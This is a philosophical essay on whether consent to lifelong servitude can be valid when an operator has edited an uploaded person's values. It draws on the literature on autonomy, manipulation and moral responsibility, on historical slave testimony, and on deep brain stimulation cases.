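John Christman rejects the premise that no slave leads an autonomous life. He argues that Oshana builds an ideal of equality into her definition of autonomy, so that nobody in a steep hierarchy counts as governing herself, however carefully she chose her place in it. He thinks people can autonomously accept subordination. Andrea Westlund adds that if a fundamentalist woman freely and authentically accepts a subordinate position, it seems disrespectful to tell her that the position alone stops her from governing herself.

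Some real examples support them. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They know this restricts their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. They seem to have weighed the drawbacks and benefits about as well as most people weigh a marriage or a career. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* compares Oshana's and Westlund's conflicting conclusions about the Taliban example and warns that Western accounts have wildly exaggerated how oppressed Islamist women are.

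More cases may not settle this. Khader (2020) notes that arguments for views like Oshana's rely heavily on intuitions about autonomy under oppression, which feminist philosophers don't all share. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana regards the same person as a central example of its loss. Critics also continue to charge that her view invites paternalism, and *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) responds to that charge.

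Catriona Mackenzie partly accommodates both sides by distinguishing between having opportunities to direct one's life, having the skills to make and carry out one's own decisions, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Suzy Killmister, in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2018), likewise divides autonomy into several dimensions, so a person can have much of one and little of another. An oppressed woman's values can then be fully her own even though she has little power to act on them. This seems more accurate than simply calling her autonomous or not.

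Content-neutral theories of autonomy don't justify what Nora's operator did. Marilyn Friedman, who also defends such a theory, accepts that a woman may autonomously rank her own future autonomy below other things she cares about. But Walsh notes that Friedman also requires reflection free from manipulation and deception. Christman asks how a person came to have her values. Both can object to the edit without objecting in principle to a life of service.

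### Monks and soldiers

Owners would probably prefer to compare Nora to people whom nobody pities for choosing obedience. A monk promises to obey his abbot for life, and a soldier gives up control over where he lives, what he wears and sometimes whether he survives. If they can consent to obey, it may seem arbitrary to deny that Nora can.

Following Jon Elster, Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, treats a nun's or monk's vows as a commitment made in advance. The monk fully chooses a way of life that may later stop him from doing as he wishes. The Rule of St Benedict requires a newcomer to wait about a year, hear the rule read through three times, and know each time that he is free to go. If he leaves, the abbot can change his mind only by talking to him.

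A monk who breaks his vows today may face his church's disapproval, but in most countries the police won't bring him back. In medieval England, a religious superior could ask for a royal writ ordering officers to arrest a runaway monk and return him. That monk was much closer to bondage than a monk today, even if his faith was just as sincere.

Soldiers are a harder case, because armies do arrest deserters. But a volunteer's term ends, and until then his officers are bound by the law. They can't sell him or use him as a private servant, and he may refuse a plainly criminal order. Nora's contract has no end date, and only the owner decides what it requires of her.

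So accepting the monk's consent doesn't commit us to accepting Nora's. But the comparison is a problem for Oshana, who seems committed to saying that a monk under strict obedience lacks autonomy. She could reply that he has given up something valuable for something he values more. That reply is plausible, but it implies that a life's lack of autonomy isn't enough to condemn it.

### The deferential wife

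Perhaps willing servants trouble people because of their attitude to themselves. In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), Thomas Hill discussed a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. She doesn't expect him to give way on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Hill thought there was something morally defective about her, but found this puzzling because, if she sacrifices only her own interests, it isn't clear what right anyone else has to complain.

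His answer was that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, he explained that a person may fail in this way because she doesn't know she is anyone's equal, or because she knows it but values it less than she should. On this view, deferring to someone isn't always servile. A woman who knows she is her husband's equal might still move for his job because it pays twice as much as hers.

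A careful operator would leave edited Nora's knowledge of her rights intact, so if Hill's criticism applies to her, it must be because she undervalues those rights. She might reply that she has nothing against equality and just enjoys being useful. That would explain why she wants the work, but not why she is willing to let another person forbid her to stop. Someone who cared about her standing as an equal would want a very good reason before agreeing to that, and the owner has given her none.

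Some philosophers make self-respect a condition of autonomy. Paul Benson holds that an autonomous person must regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. Westlund's test is whether she is disposed to answer criticism of her commitments. The wife would probably fail Westlund's test, because any answers she gave would be her husband's. The edited Nora could pass, because she can explain why she thinks independence is overrated, listen to objections and reply to them. An operator who knew about the test could edit her to make sure she passed.

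Susan Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference even if she reasoned better, with full information and a vivid sense of the alternatives, because habitual servility is part of who she is. To change, she would need something like a conversion. The same seems true of Nora after the edit, although the operator first had to convert her to servility.

Hill's argument helps more to explain why Nora's attitude is regrettable than to decide whether her consent counts. It also sounds harsh when applied to her. The wife may be partly responsible for not standing up for herself, but Nora did stand up for herself, and the operator edited her because of it. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) uses the wife in an argument about artificial servants, who would have had no such chance to object.

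### Widows who said they were well

The third use of the happy slave is as an objection to measuring welfare by satisfied preferences. It follows Sen and Nussbaum's argument about women who accept deprivation. If getting what one prefers were enough for welfare, a contented slave might be better off than a restless free man, and the slave's master could take credit for making him so.

Karavolas retells another of Sen's examples, about health. In a 1944 survey by an institute in Calcutta, nearly half the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows said they were ill, and none chose "indifferent", although widows were traditionally among the worst-off people in society and lacked basic nutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers.

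Karavolas objects that the widows misjudged their health rather than preferring to be unhealthy. This is a good objection to calling their preferences adaptive, and it also suggests a repair: count only what people would want or feel if they knew the facts. That would resolve the widows' case but not edited Nora's, because she already knows the facts and is delighted with them.

L. W. Sumner proposed another repair in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996): counting a person's satisfaction with her life only if it is autonomous as well as informed. Nora's satisfaction would then count for less because of where it came from. But this repair makes her welfare depend on a theory of autonomy, so it can't help us choose between such theories.

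One could instead say that freedom is good for people whether or not they want it. But Karavolas quotes Peter Railton's observation that what is good for someone should be something she would find at least somewhat compelling. Edited Nora might be completely indifferent to freedom, even on reflection, and it would then be fairly hard to believe that freedom does much for her.

So the welfare argument is the weakest of the three against her owner, though her happiness wouldn't entitle him to keep her.

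### What enslaved people told strangers

All of this assumes that the slave is content. Actual slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were, but the historical record gives good reason not to believe them.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that enslaved people almost always told anyone who asked that they were contented, because slaveholders punished complaints and sent spies among them. Colonel Lloyd, for example, owned so many people that he didn't recognise them all. One day he met a man on the road and asked whom he belonged to and whether his master treated him well. The man said that he belonged to Colonel Lloyd and that the colonel did not treat him well. A few weeks later the overseer told the man he would be sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master, and he never saw his family again.

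Douglass himself had said that his master was kind when people asked, and he didn't think this was exactly a lie, because he was comparing the man with other slaveholders nearby. A sincere answer could therefore mean much less than the person asking supposed.

The fear outlasted slavery. In 1937, two interviewers from the Federal Writers' Project spoke separately to Susan Hamlin, an elderly woman in Charleston who had been born a slave. She praised her old master to the white interviewer, but told the Black interviewer about whippings and about mothers screaming as traders took their children.

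Douglass also described how masters tried to produce real contentment. They kept people from learning to read. At Christmas they encouraged days of heavy drinking, so that people would grow sick of what they took to be freedom and go back to the fields with some relief. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one".

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill thought that men had attempted something similar with their wives. He wrote that most men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used women's whole education to make them willing.

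An edit can produce contentment where these methods mostly failed. Edited Nora isn't afraid, she isn't comparing her owner with worse ones, she can read whatever she likes, and her thinking is unimpaired. Douglass's reasons for disbelieving reports of contentment therefore don't show that her report is insincere.

They do show that an inspector who asked her whether she was happy would learn almost nothing about whether anyone had wronged her. An unedited upload who feared deletion would give the same cheerful answers, and she would have even more reason to do so than the man on the road, because her owner could record all her conversations.

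### Two ways to reject the contract

Suppose the inspector somehow confirms that Nora is sincere. There are still two quite different grounds for refusing to let the owner keep her.

One is that her consent is invalid because of how the operator got it. Don Herzog's *Happy Slaves* (1989) criticises what he calls consent theory, which pictures society as a collection of free individuals and explains or justifies its arrangements by what they choose. A contented slave is a problem for such theories because people's choices can't justify an arrangement unless they are independent of it, and his may be a product of his slavery. Herzog thinks a government can have the consent of the governed in the sense that it responds to what they want. Nora's operator did the reverse, changing what she wanted until it matched the contract. Enoch's view that injustice can spoil a preference also implies that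 her consent is invalid, as do Friedman's and Christman's theories if the edit counts as manipulation under them.

The other ground is that consent cannot make bondage acceptable, however the person came to give it. This is Pettit's position, and Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of it. Mill thought we should generally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty. Regard for his liberty is then no reason to uphold the sale, so Mill concluded that the law should treat it as void.

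Robert Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Another objection is that Mill's argument threatens other choices that people can't take back. But following Mill would involve less legal interference than it may seem, because a court that voids the contract only refuses to help the owner when Nora doesn't turn up for work.

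Mill was less careful about where people's wishes come from. Although he detested Mormon polygamy, he opposed using force against it, partly because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch calls this a disturbing and rare failure, because Mill treated the women's agreement as settling the matter without asking what had shaped it. Mill did insist, though, that anyone dissatisfied must be free to leave. A reader who relied only on *On Liberty* might therefore conclude that Nora's contract is void but see no problem with her consent.

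Either ground can apply without the other. Suppose an unedited upload with plenty of money and good friends thinks about lifelong service for ten years, then signs the same contract as Nora. Her consent may be as valid as consent can be, which would leave only Mill's and Pettit's objections. Or suppose Nora's owner removes the clause that keeps her from leaving. Mill's argument about slavery no longer applies, but the operator still got her agreement by rewriting her. Anyone who thinks the rewriting invalidates her agreement to bondage will think it invalidates her agreement to an ordinary job too.

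Striking out the clause would also help Nora less than it would help a human servant. If her owner can still edit her, he can wait until she thinks of leaving and then remove the thought. A right to leave would do very little to protect an upload without a right not to be edited.

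## The reprogrammed student: desires installed by someone else

Nora's case has well-known precedents in the literature on free will. Since the 1990s, the philosopher Alfred Mele has told stories about people whose values are replaced by someone else while they sleep. He uses the stories to argue that a person's past can affect whether she is responsible for what she does, even if she now thinks exactly like someone with an ordinary past. The debate is mostly about blame and credit, so only some of it applies to consent.

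### Ann and Beth

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. She has thought about her priorities for years and is confident that long days in the office would destroy what is good about her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. In Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, which adapts the case from Mele, the dean hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they decide it is how she ranks her values. Brainwashers then install the same ranking in Beth and remove every value that competes with it. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a journal manuscript, which she wouldn't have done before. Bales tells a shorter version in which the women are graduate students and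 the dean hypnotises Beth himself.

Beth is now Ann's psychological twin, at least in the respects that matter here, yet many people think that Ann runs her own life and that Beth no longer does. If the two women do differ in autonomy, the difference must come from how they came to think as they do.

Edited Nora could have a twin too. Another upload might have on her own come to want lifelong service, after years of thought, and the operator could use her as his model for editing Nora, as the dean used Ann.

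### Frankfurt's answer

Harry Frankfurt denied that the difference in history matters. His is the best-known structural theory of autonomy, meaning that what matters about a desire is how it fits the person's present attitudes, whatever its origin. He explained it with two drug addicts, whom Talbert (2009) describes in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. The willing addict will take the drug whatever he thinks about his addiction, but he is glad to have the desire and wants it to move him. The unwilling addict hates the desire and takes the drug anyway. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict has made the desire his own by endorsing it and may be to blame for acting on it, but the unwilling addict may not be, because her desire is in a sense alien to her.

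Mele and others asked what happens if somebody else installs the endorsement along with the desire. Frankfurt accepted that if a man is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). He required only that the man's desires be reasonably well integrated with the rest of his psychology. The dean's brainwashers were thorough, so Beth meets that requirement, and Frankfurt would hold her as responsible as Ann. He also wrote that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice doesn't affect how autonomous it is. By that standard, the edited Nora chooses her bondage autonomously.

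This is less strange than it sounds, at least about blame. In another of Mele's stories, manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injured someone, her victim could reasonably blame her. He thinks blame responds to the ill will people show us, and Beth's ill will would be real. The victim can recognise it without knowing whether Beth had any part in becoming who she is. Manuel Vargas reports the same intuition even if Beth is evil for only one day and then returns to her old self.

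### Mele's and Christman's tests

Mele's own theory is historical, meaning it judges a desire partly by how the person came to have it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he described a kind of compulsion that stops a person from holding a value autonomously. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), this compulsion has two main parts. The value must have entered the person's mind in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles. She must also be practically unable to shed it, which means her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions under which she could.

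Mele needs both parts. Martin Luther reportedly told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be just as incapable of giving up caring about his children. Neither seems less autonomous for it, presumably because they didn't acquire their values through bypassing. Mele also makes exceptions for someone who arranges the bypassing herself and for someone whose other values, past or present, would support the new one.

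The operator installed Nora's wish to serve while she was paused, so it bypassed her completely. Whether she can give it up depends on how he installed it. He might argue that she is free to change her mind but never wants to. If that were true, she wouldn't meet Mele's definition of compulsion. But Mele offered such compulsion as one way to lose autonomy and didn't claim it was the only one. The operator's argument is also a little hard to believe, because he needs her to be willing for life.

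Mele's more recent rule concerns responsibility, and he wrote it for extreme cases. A person isn't responsible for an action if (1) his long-standing values ruled out his even wanting to do such a thing; (2) he was responsible for having those values; (3) manipulators have just changed them without his consent so that the action attracts him; and (4) he now either can't intentionally do anything else or could do so only by drawing on values that the manipulators also gave him. Nora may not meet the first condition. She read the contract and refused it, but that doesn't show that she could never have been tempted. Her defenders can still argue that she isn't responsible, because Mele's rule, too, gives only a sufficient condition.

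John Christman's test is easier to apply. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions from a 1991 paper. The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

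Nora didn't resist the edit, but only because she wasn't running. If she had been able to watch the operator at work, she would have done all she could to stop him, so her wish to serve fails the test. This result depends on using the answer Nora would have given while the desire was being formed, because edited Nora would have told the operator to carry on.

### Professor Plum

Nobody chooses the causes that first shaped them, so anyone who says that Beth's history disqualifies her has to explain why everyone else's doesn't. Derk Pereboom turned this difficulty into an argument with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. Turyn (2026) briefly states the four stories in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*.

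- Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain just before he decides, which makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and he chooses to kill White.
- Neuroscientists programme Plum at birth so that he will often reason selfishly. Years later he gets the opportunity and takes it.
- Nobody programmes Plum, but he grows up in a community that encourages selfish reasoning.
- Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and in that future he kills White.

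In all four stories, Plum meets the usual structural conditions for responsibility. For instance, he responds to reasons and approves of the desires he acts on. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring stories differ in any way that matters to responsibility, so since Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists steer his decision, he isn't responsible in the ordinary world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for this in all four stories is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

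His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* divides the replies into soft-line replies, which find a relevant difference between the manipulated person and the ordinary one, and hard-line replies, which accept that the manipulated person is responsible.

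The best-known hard-line reply is Michael McKenna's *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008). McKenna takes the stories in reverse order, starting with the ordinary Plum. He says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should begin undecided. If Pereboom is right that neighbouring stories don't differ in any relevant way, she should still be undecided when she gets back to the story with the neuroscientists. McKenna supports this with real cases, such as new parents and religious converts who report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. We usually still hold such people responsible.

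Turyn gives a soft-line reply that relies on the philosophical idea of masking. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists who interfere with Plum's reasoning mask his ability to decide on the basis of reasons, and that determinism by itself masks nothing. If so, there is a relevant difference between the Plum whose decision they steer and the Plum they programmed at birth. It is less clear that this helps Nora, because her operator had finished his work before she picked up the contract, and when she signed, nothing was interfering with her ability to reason from the values she had.

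Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* reports that many compatibilists say manipulated people strike us as unfree because manipulation damages their psychological capacities. This explanation has the same problem, since a competent edit might do no such damage.

### People without a past

If acting responsibly required a good history, nobody could be responsible for the first thing she ever did. Mele worries about this because of Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values already in place and the power to shed any of them. He isn't sure she is possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of thought implies that a being who appeared this way would have no thoughts. But if she is possible, Mele thinks she could be responsible for what she does in her first moment. He therefore requires only that a person lack a certain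 kind of bad history, and Athena meets that requirement because she has no history.

Mele also describes "minutelings". Technicians grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The creature wakes up, makes a decision, and lives for a minute at most. Mele takes no position on whether it is responsible for the decision, but he believes it is a different person from the one whose psychology it has.

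A minuteling is very like an upload, apart from its short life. This gives us some reason to prefer Mele's negative requirement for consent. Suppose the original Nora, the upload who refused the contract, was a new person rather than a continuation of the biological woman. If authority over one's own life required a long history of one's own, her refusal on her first morning would have had no authority, and the operator could have ignored it. That seems plainly wrong. Her refusal counts under the negative requirement, because nobody had tampered with her.

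An operator might use the case of Athena to defend himself. He could say that the edited Nora, like Athena, is a new person, who came into existence when he restarted the program, so he never manipulated her. But he must then admit that he ended or suspended the original Nora to replace her with a servant, and he has to justify creating a person who wants to serve him.

Cyr thinks cases like these count against all historical theories. Ordinary children also begin their moral lives with values they aren't responsible for, and at some point a child does something she is at least a little responsible for. Cyr argues that if luck in her character doesn't rule out the child's responsibility, it can't rule out Beth's. Mele replies that children have some control over their values before they are responsible for anything, since they learn from what happens when they misbehave. Cyr answers with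 two little boys, Tony and Anton, who have the same values and abilities, but manipulators have just given Anton his. Neither boy is morally responsible for what he is like, so Cyr thinks that if Tony is responsible for what he does next, so is Anton. Mele disagrees, and it is unclear what would settle the dispute.

Cyr's position lies between Frankfurt's and Mele's. He holds that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less responsible than Ann would be, because Beth had no control over the values she acted on. Her responsibility can grow as she reflects on those values and reshapes them, much as a child's does. Mele also allows for recovery. In one continuation of the story, Beth lives with her new values for a year and comes to embrace them as part of a package that supports what she has always valued most, which the manipulation did not change.

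If autonomy recovers in the same way, Nora signs her contract at about the worst possible time, soon after the edit, when she has had no chance to make the new values her own. She may gain more control over her values in later years, but by then the contract prevents her from acting on any change of mind.

### Whether she can be blamed and still not consent

Philosophers who would blame Beth needn't accept Nora's signature as valid consent. Enoch separates the autonomy that makes consent important from the freedom that philosophers connect with responsibility. He thinks it is at least possible to lead an autonomous life even if moral responsibility is an illusion. Someone could also be fully responsible for choosing a life with very little autonomy, and he suggests that a cult member might be an example. John Martin Fischer has used a similar distinction to defend a hard line about blame.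 He argues that when we sense something is wrong with manipulated people, we are sensing that they lack autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. If Fischer is right, the judgement that most people make about Beth still applies to whether she can consent.

Talbert's argument is also unconvincing when applied to consent. Suppose edited Nora cheated another upload out of its savings. The other upload would have good reason to resent her, because she showed it contempt and it had no part in making her contemptuous. When the operator enforces the contract, the question is whether he wrongs Nora, not whether she wronged someone else. His treatment of her would be wrong if she hadn't agreed to it, and he claims her permission on the basis of an attitude that he gave her.

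Patrick Todd imagines God designing a deterministic world in the knowledge that a man called Ernie will commit a murder in it. It would be odd for God to blame Ernie. Todd takes this as evidence that Ernie isn't blameworthy at all, which would count against compatibilism. Some of his critics reply that the oddness comes more from God's own involvement in the murder, and that it wouldn't affect blame from anybody else. Whoever is right about Ernie, the critics' point applies to Nora's operator. Even if some people could rely on her signature, he would have the least right to.

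Pereboom's conclusion is harder to accept when we apply his series to consent. He concludes that nobody is responsible in the sense he has in mind, but almost nobody would conclude that no one has ever validly agreed to have a tooth out. So we start out confident that ordinary consent is valid, whereas McKenna starts out undecided about the ordinary case. But if there are no relevant differences between the cases in the series, McKenna's method then implies that consent is valid even when neuroscientists produce it by altering someone's brain.

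Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find a difference between the cases, and an obvious candidate for consent is whether somebody wronged the person to get it. This should matter because consent governs what people may do to each other. The neuroscientists wrong Plum by tampering with his brain, while the laws of nature don't wrong anyone. That might not affect whether Plum deserves blame for killing White, since White is dead either way and had nothing to do with the neuroscientists, but it does matter to whether the neuroscientists could hold Plum to a contract. Enoch's view that injustice can make a preference nonautonomous relies on this sort of difference. On his view, the case of the Plum with the selfish upbringing is a matter of degree, which seems right because upbringings vary a great deal in how unjust they are.

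Some influence is harmless. Mele describes Carl, who has sworn off snacks and gives in about one day in ten. A prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl a craving of the usual strength, and he eats. Mele thinks Carl is probably still responsible. Cyr objects that the prankster could strengthen the message little by little until it controlled Carl as thoroughly as the brainwashers controlled Beth, with no obvious point at which responsibility would suddenly vanish. He prefers to say that responsibility declines gradually. Consent could decline gradually too, although a court would still have to decide at what point to stop enforcing the contract. Wherever it set that point, it would not enforce a contract that depended on an edit that replaced an adult's settled values overnight.

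### Editing someone to pass the test

Suppose a court tests whether an upload's consent is genuine by examining her as she is now. The operator knows which test the court will use.

If the court asks only whether Nora wants the job, the smallest edit the operator could make is probably to give her a desire to serve. That might leave her like the unwilling addict, pulled towards service and disgusted with herself for it, so a sensible court would require more.

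The court could follow Frankfurt and ask whether she wants to be moved by that desire. The operator then edits her attitude to the desire too. Frankfurt's critics have long asked what gives this approval its authority, since it seems to need approval from a higher level, and so on. The operator can't install infinitely many levels of approval, but no human being has them either. Frankfurt's solution was that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If one such commitment is enough for the rest of us, the operator needs to install only one.

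Requiring the desire to fit with everything else she values doesn't help much, because a larger edit could change those values too. Christman (1991) noted in *Autonomy and Personal History* that conditioning can give a person a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that severe enough conditioning could keep her whole life coherent.

The court might next tell Nora where her desire came from and see whether she still approves of it. Robert Young proposed a test along these lines in 1980. Christman objected that the conditioning might be strong enough to control how the person reacted to the news as well. Edited Nora took the news well because the edit had made her care less about independence. The operator could also persuade her that the origin of a desire never matters, a view she could support by citing Frankfurt. Christman remarks that for any way of forming desires that seems to destroy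 autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. If such a person is possible, the operator can copy her attitude into someone who never held it.

Finally, the court could give Nora a year to think it over, with good books and honest advisers. This is the most attractive of the four tests, but a story of Mele's shows its flaw. Sweet Sally is one of the gentlest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase the values that make her gentle and replace them with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. They leave her memory alone. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour called George. The desire surprises her, so she thinks about it and correctly concludes that it fits her values. She finds no good reason against the murder, provided she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon.

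Sally reasoned soundly, but the only values she had to reason from came from Chuck. Weimer argues more generally that a manipulator can leave his victim's capacity for self-criticism intact and put the new values at the centre of her identity. She will then mostly use them to judge the rest of her life and seldom question them. A longer period of reflection would give Nora more time to bring her remaining attitudes into line with what the operator installed.

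Christman later revised his theory to combine the last two tests. It now says that a value is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection in light of its history. Weimer objects that the person's present mind still determines how she would respond, so the theory will have trouble with psychological twins. The revision seems to be a step backwards for Nora, because Christman's original conditions could draw on how she would have reacted while the desire was forming, when she was still the woman who had refused.

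The four tests fail for the same reason, and one can put the argument generally.

1. The result of the test depends only on the subject's present attitudes.
2. Some possible person who came to want lifelong service by herself, with no interference, would pass it.
3. The operator can edit Nora until her attitudes match that person's in every respect on which the result depends.
4. So edited Nora will pass.

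Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying the second step and designing a test that no willing servant could pass. Such a test would amount to a ban on consenting to bondage, which Mill gave reasons for. But it would treat edited and unedited servants alike, so it wouldn't detect manufactured consent.

The third step is an assumption about technology, and early editors may well fall short of it. A clumsy edit could leave Nora confused or divided, and a test of her present attitudes might then catch it. The operator can reduce the risk of detection by giving her the test in private first and restoring the snapshot if she fails. The court's test would still have some use, since an upload who failed it would clearly not have given good consent. But if Nora passed, the court would learn very little about whether anyone had edited her.

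Stricter tests might even make things worse. The operator has to change only one desire to get past a court that asks what Nora wants, but he may have to replace most of what she cares about if the court lets her reflect for a year. A court that kept raising its standards while looking only at her present attitudes would give operators a reason to replace more and more of the original person.

The operator can't edit the past, so a historical test is harder to cheat. He could still try to beat Christman's 1991 test in two steps, first making Nora indifferent to being edited, then waking her up and installing the wish to serve while she watched. She wouldn't resist, and she would be thinking clearly. But the original Nora would certainly have resisted becoming indifferent. Christman's reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extends his model from desires to values and character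 traits, so the court could apply the same test to the indifference. It would have to keep going back until it reached attitudes that no editor had supplied.

To do that, the court would need to know what happened. It couldn't rely on Nora's memory, because the operator can edit that too, and he probably keeps the company's records. It would need evidence from outside her present mind, most obviously a snapshot from before the edit.

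### When nobody did it

A historical test also has to specify what kind of history is bad. Nora's new values bypassed her thinking, and somebody imposed them on her against her will. These usually happen together, but one can occur without the other. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house in the night. She wakes up with much the same murderous values as Sally, deliberates in the same way and kills her neighbour. Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favour theories that focus on the manipulator over theories that focus on bypassing. De Marco replies that they give a bypassing theorist no reason to switch.

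A related dispute began in 2025 over how talking to AI systems affects people. Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez had argued that such conversations can change people's values without their noticing, and that this can alienate them from their own identity. They called this an inauthentic value shift. Aboodi replied that such shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but aren't a separate problem otherwise. He also thought that worrying about authenticity and autonomy was peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) answer him in *Inauthentic Value Shifts: More than Manipulation*.

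For an upload, the equivalent of Natalie's storm would be a disk fault. Suppose a corrupted file leaves Nora longing to serve, and a company that knows nothing about her offers her a contract for life. Enoch's criterion gives no reason to doubt her consent, since nobody treated her unjustly, but Mele's account of compulsion does if she cannot now get rid of a desire she had no part in forming.

Aboodi's position has some support from everyday life. We hold new parents and converts to the agreements they make, and we would find it very hard to live with them if we didn't. But most of them had some chance to respond to the change as it happened, and they rarely sign away the rest of their lives immediately afterward. It would be reasonable to let the Nora with the disk fault take an ordinary job straight away, and to refuse to enforce a lifelong contract she signed before anyone had told her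 about the fault. Neither side's view helps Nora's actual operator, because he manipulated her.

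## Patients whose values changed: brain stimulators and long illness

Medicine can already change what people want unintentionally, though a disk fault that rewrites someone's values is still imaginary. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a device that sends current through them. Doctors use it mainly to treat movement problems such as those of Parkinson's disease. They can adjust the current after the operation, and in a few patients the setting has affected much more than movement.

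### The Dutch patient

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who was admitted to hospital with mania three years after getting a brain stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation was causing the mania, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, had run up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood returned to normal and he recovered his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting in between controlled those symptoms without causing mania.

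That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move fairly well and look after himself. His doctors had to decide which state to ask him in. After a long ethical discussion, they concluded that when the stimulator was off, he was competent to decide about his treatment. In that state, he chose to have it on. He was therefore legally committed to a psychiatric hospital in accordance with his own wishes.

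He might well have given the same answer while manic, but his doctors asked him when he could weigh the two lives against each other. Nora was competent when she gave her operator an answer, and he altered her because he didn't like it.

As far as the published case shows, the doctors trusted the man's unstimulated state because he was competent in it, not because it was closer to how he used to be. The case therefore doesn't establish that the unaltered mind should always decide. Nor does the doctors' reason help to choose between the original Nora and the edited one, since the operator left her intelligence and memory alone. A court that followed their reasoning exactly would find both women competent, though they gave opposite answers. To prefer the original's answer, it would need another reason, such as how the edited Nora arrived at hers.

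*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) contrasts two philosophers' views of the man's decision. Felicitas Kraemer thought it had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, while Walter Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds this sort of disagreement somewhat speculative and points out that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

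The man also chose a state in which he could no longer make such choices and the law would keep him on a ward. This looks a little like bondage, even leaving aside whether people can agree in advance to being changed. But he was kept there for his own sake, and his doctors could in principle turn the current down and ask him again, whereas Nora's owner has no reason to ask her again and a good reason not to.

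### A little happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a different problem. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had a stimulator with electrodes in a part of the brain involved in reward. While his doctor was trying out settings, a stronger current made him euphoric. He and the doctor settled on a moderate one that kept his symptoms under control. He later asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be somewhat happier, and the doctor refused.

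The man was already receiving brain stimulation when he made the request, and he had just learned what euphoria was like. Both facts might be reasons to distrust the request. But if stimulation alone disqualified a wish, no patient with a working stimulator could agree to anything, including keeping it on. The moderate setting was also the one at which he was well.

The doctor could refuse without denying that the man was competent. Valid consent makes it permissible to do something to a person but doesn't oblige anyone to do it. An owner who says that turning Nora down would disrespect her overlooks this. He could politely decline even if her wish to serve were entirely her own.

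Suppose instead that a doctor notices a patient becomes very generous when his stimulator is set high. Without asking, the doctor turns up the current and suggests a large donation to the clinic. The patient is lucid, understands what he is giving away, and is delighted with his decision while the current stays high. Few people would let the clinic keep the money. The doctor has manufactured the patient's consent much as Nora's operator manufactured hers, though this patient was never uploaded.

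### How often stimulation changes people

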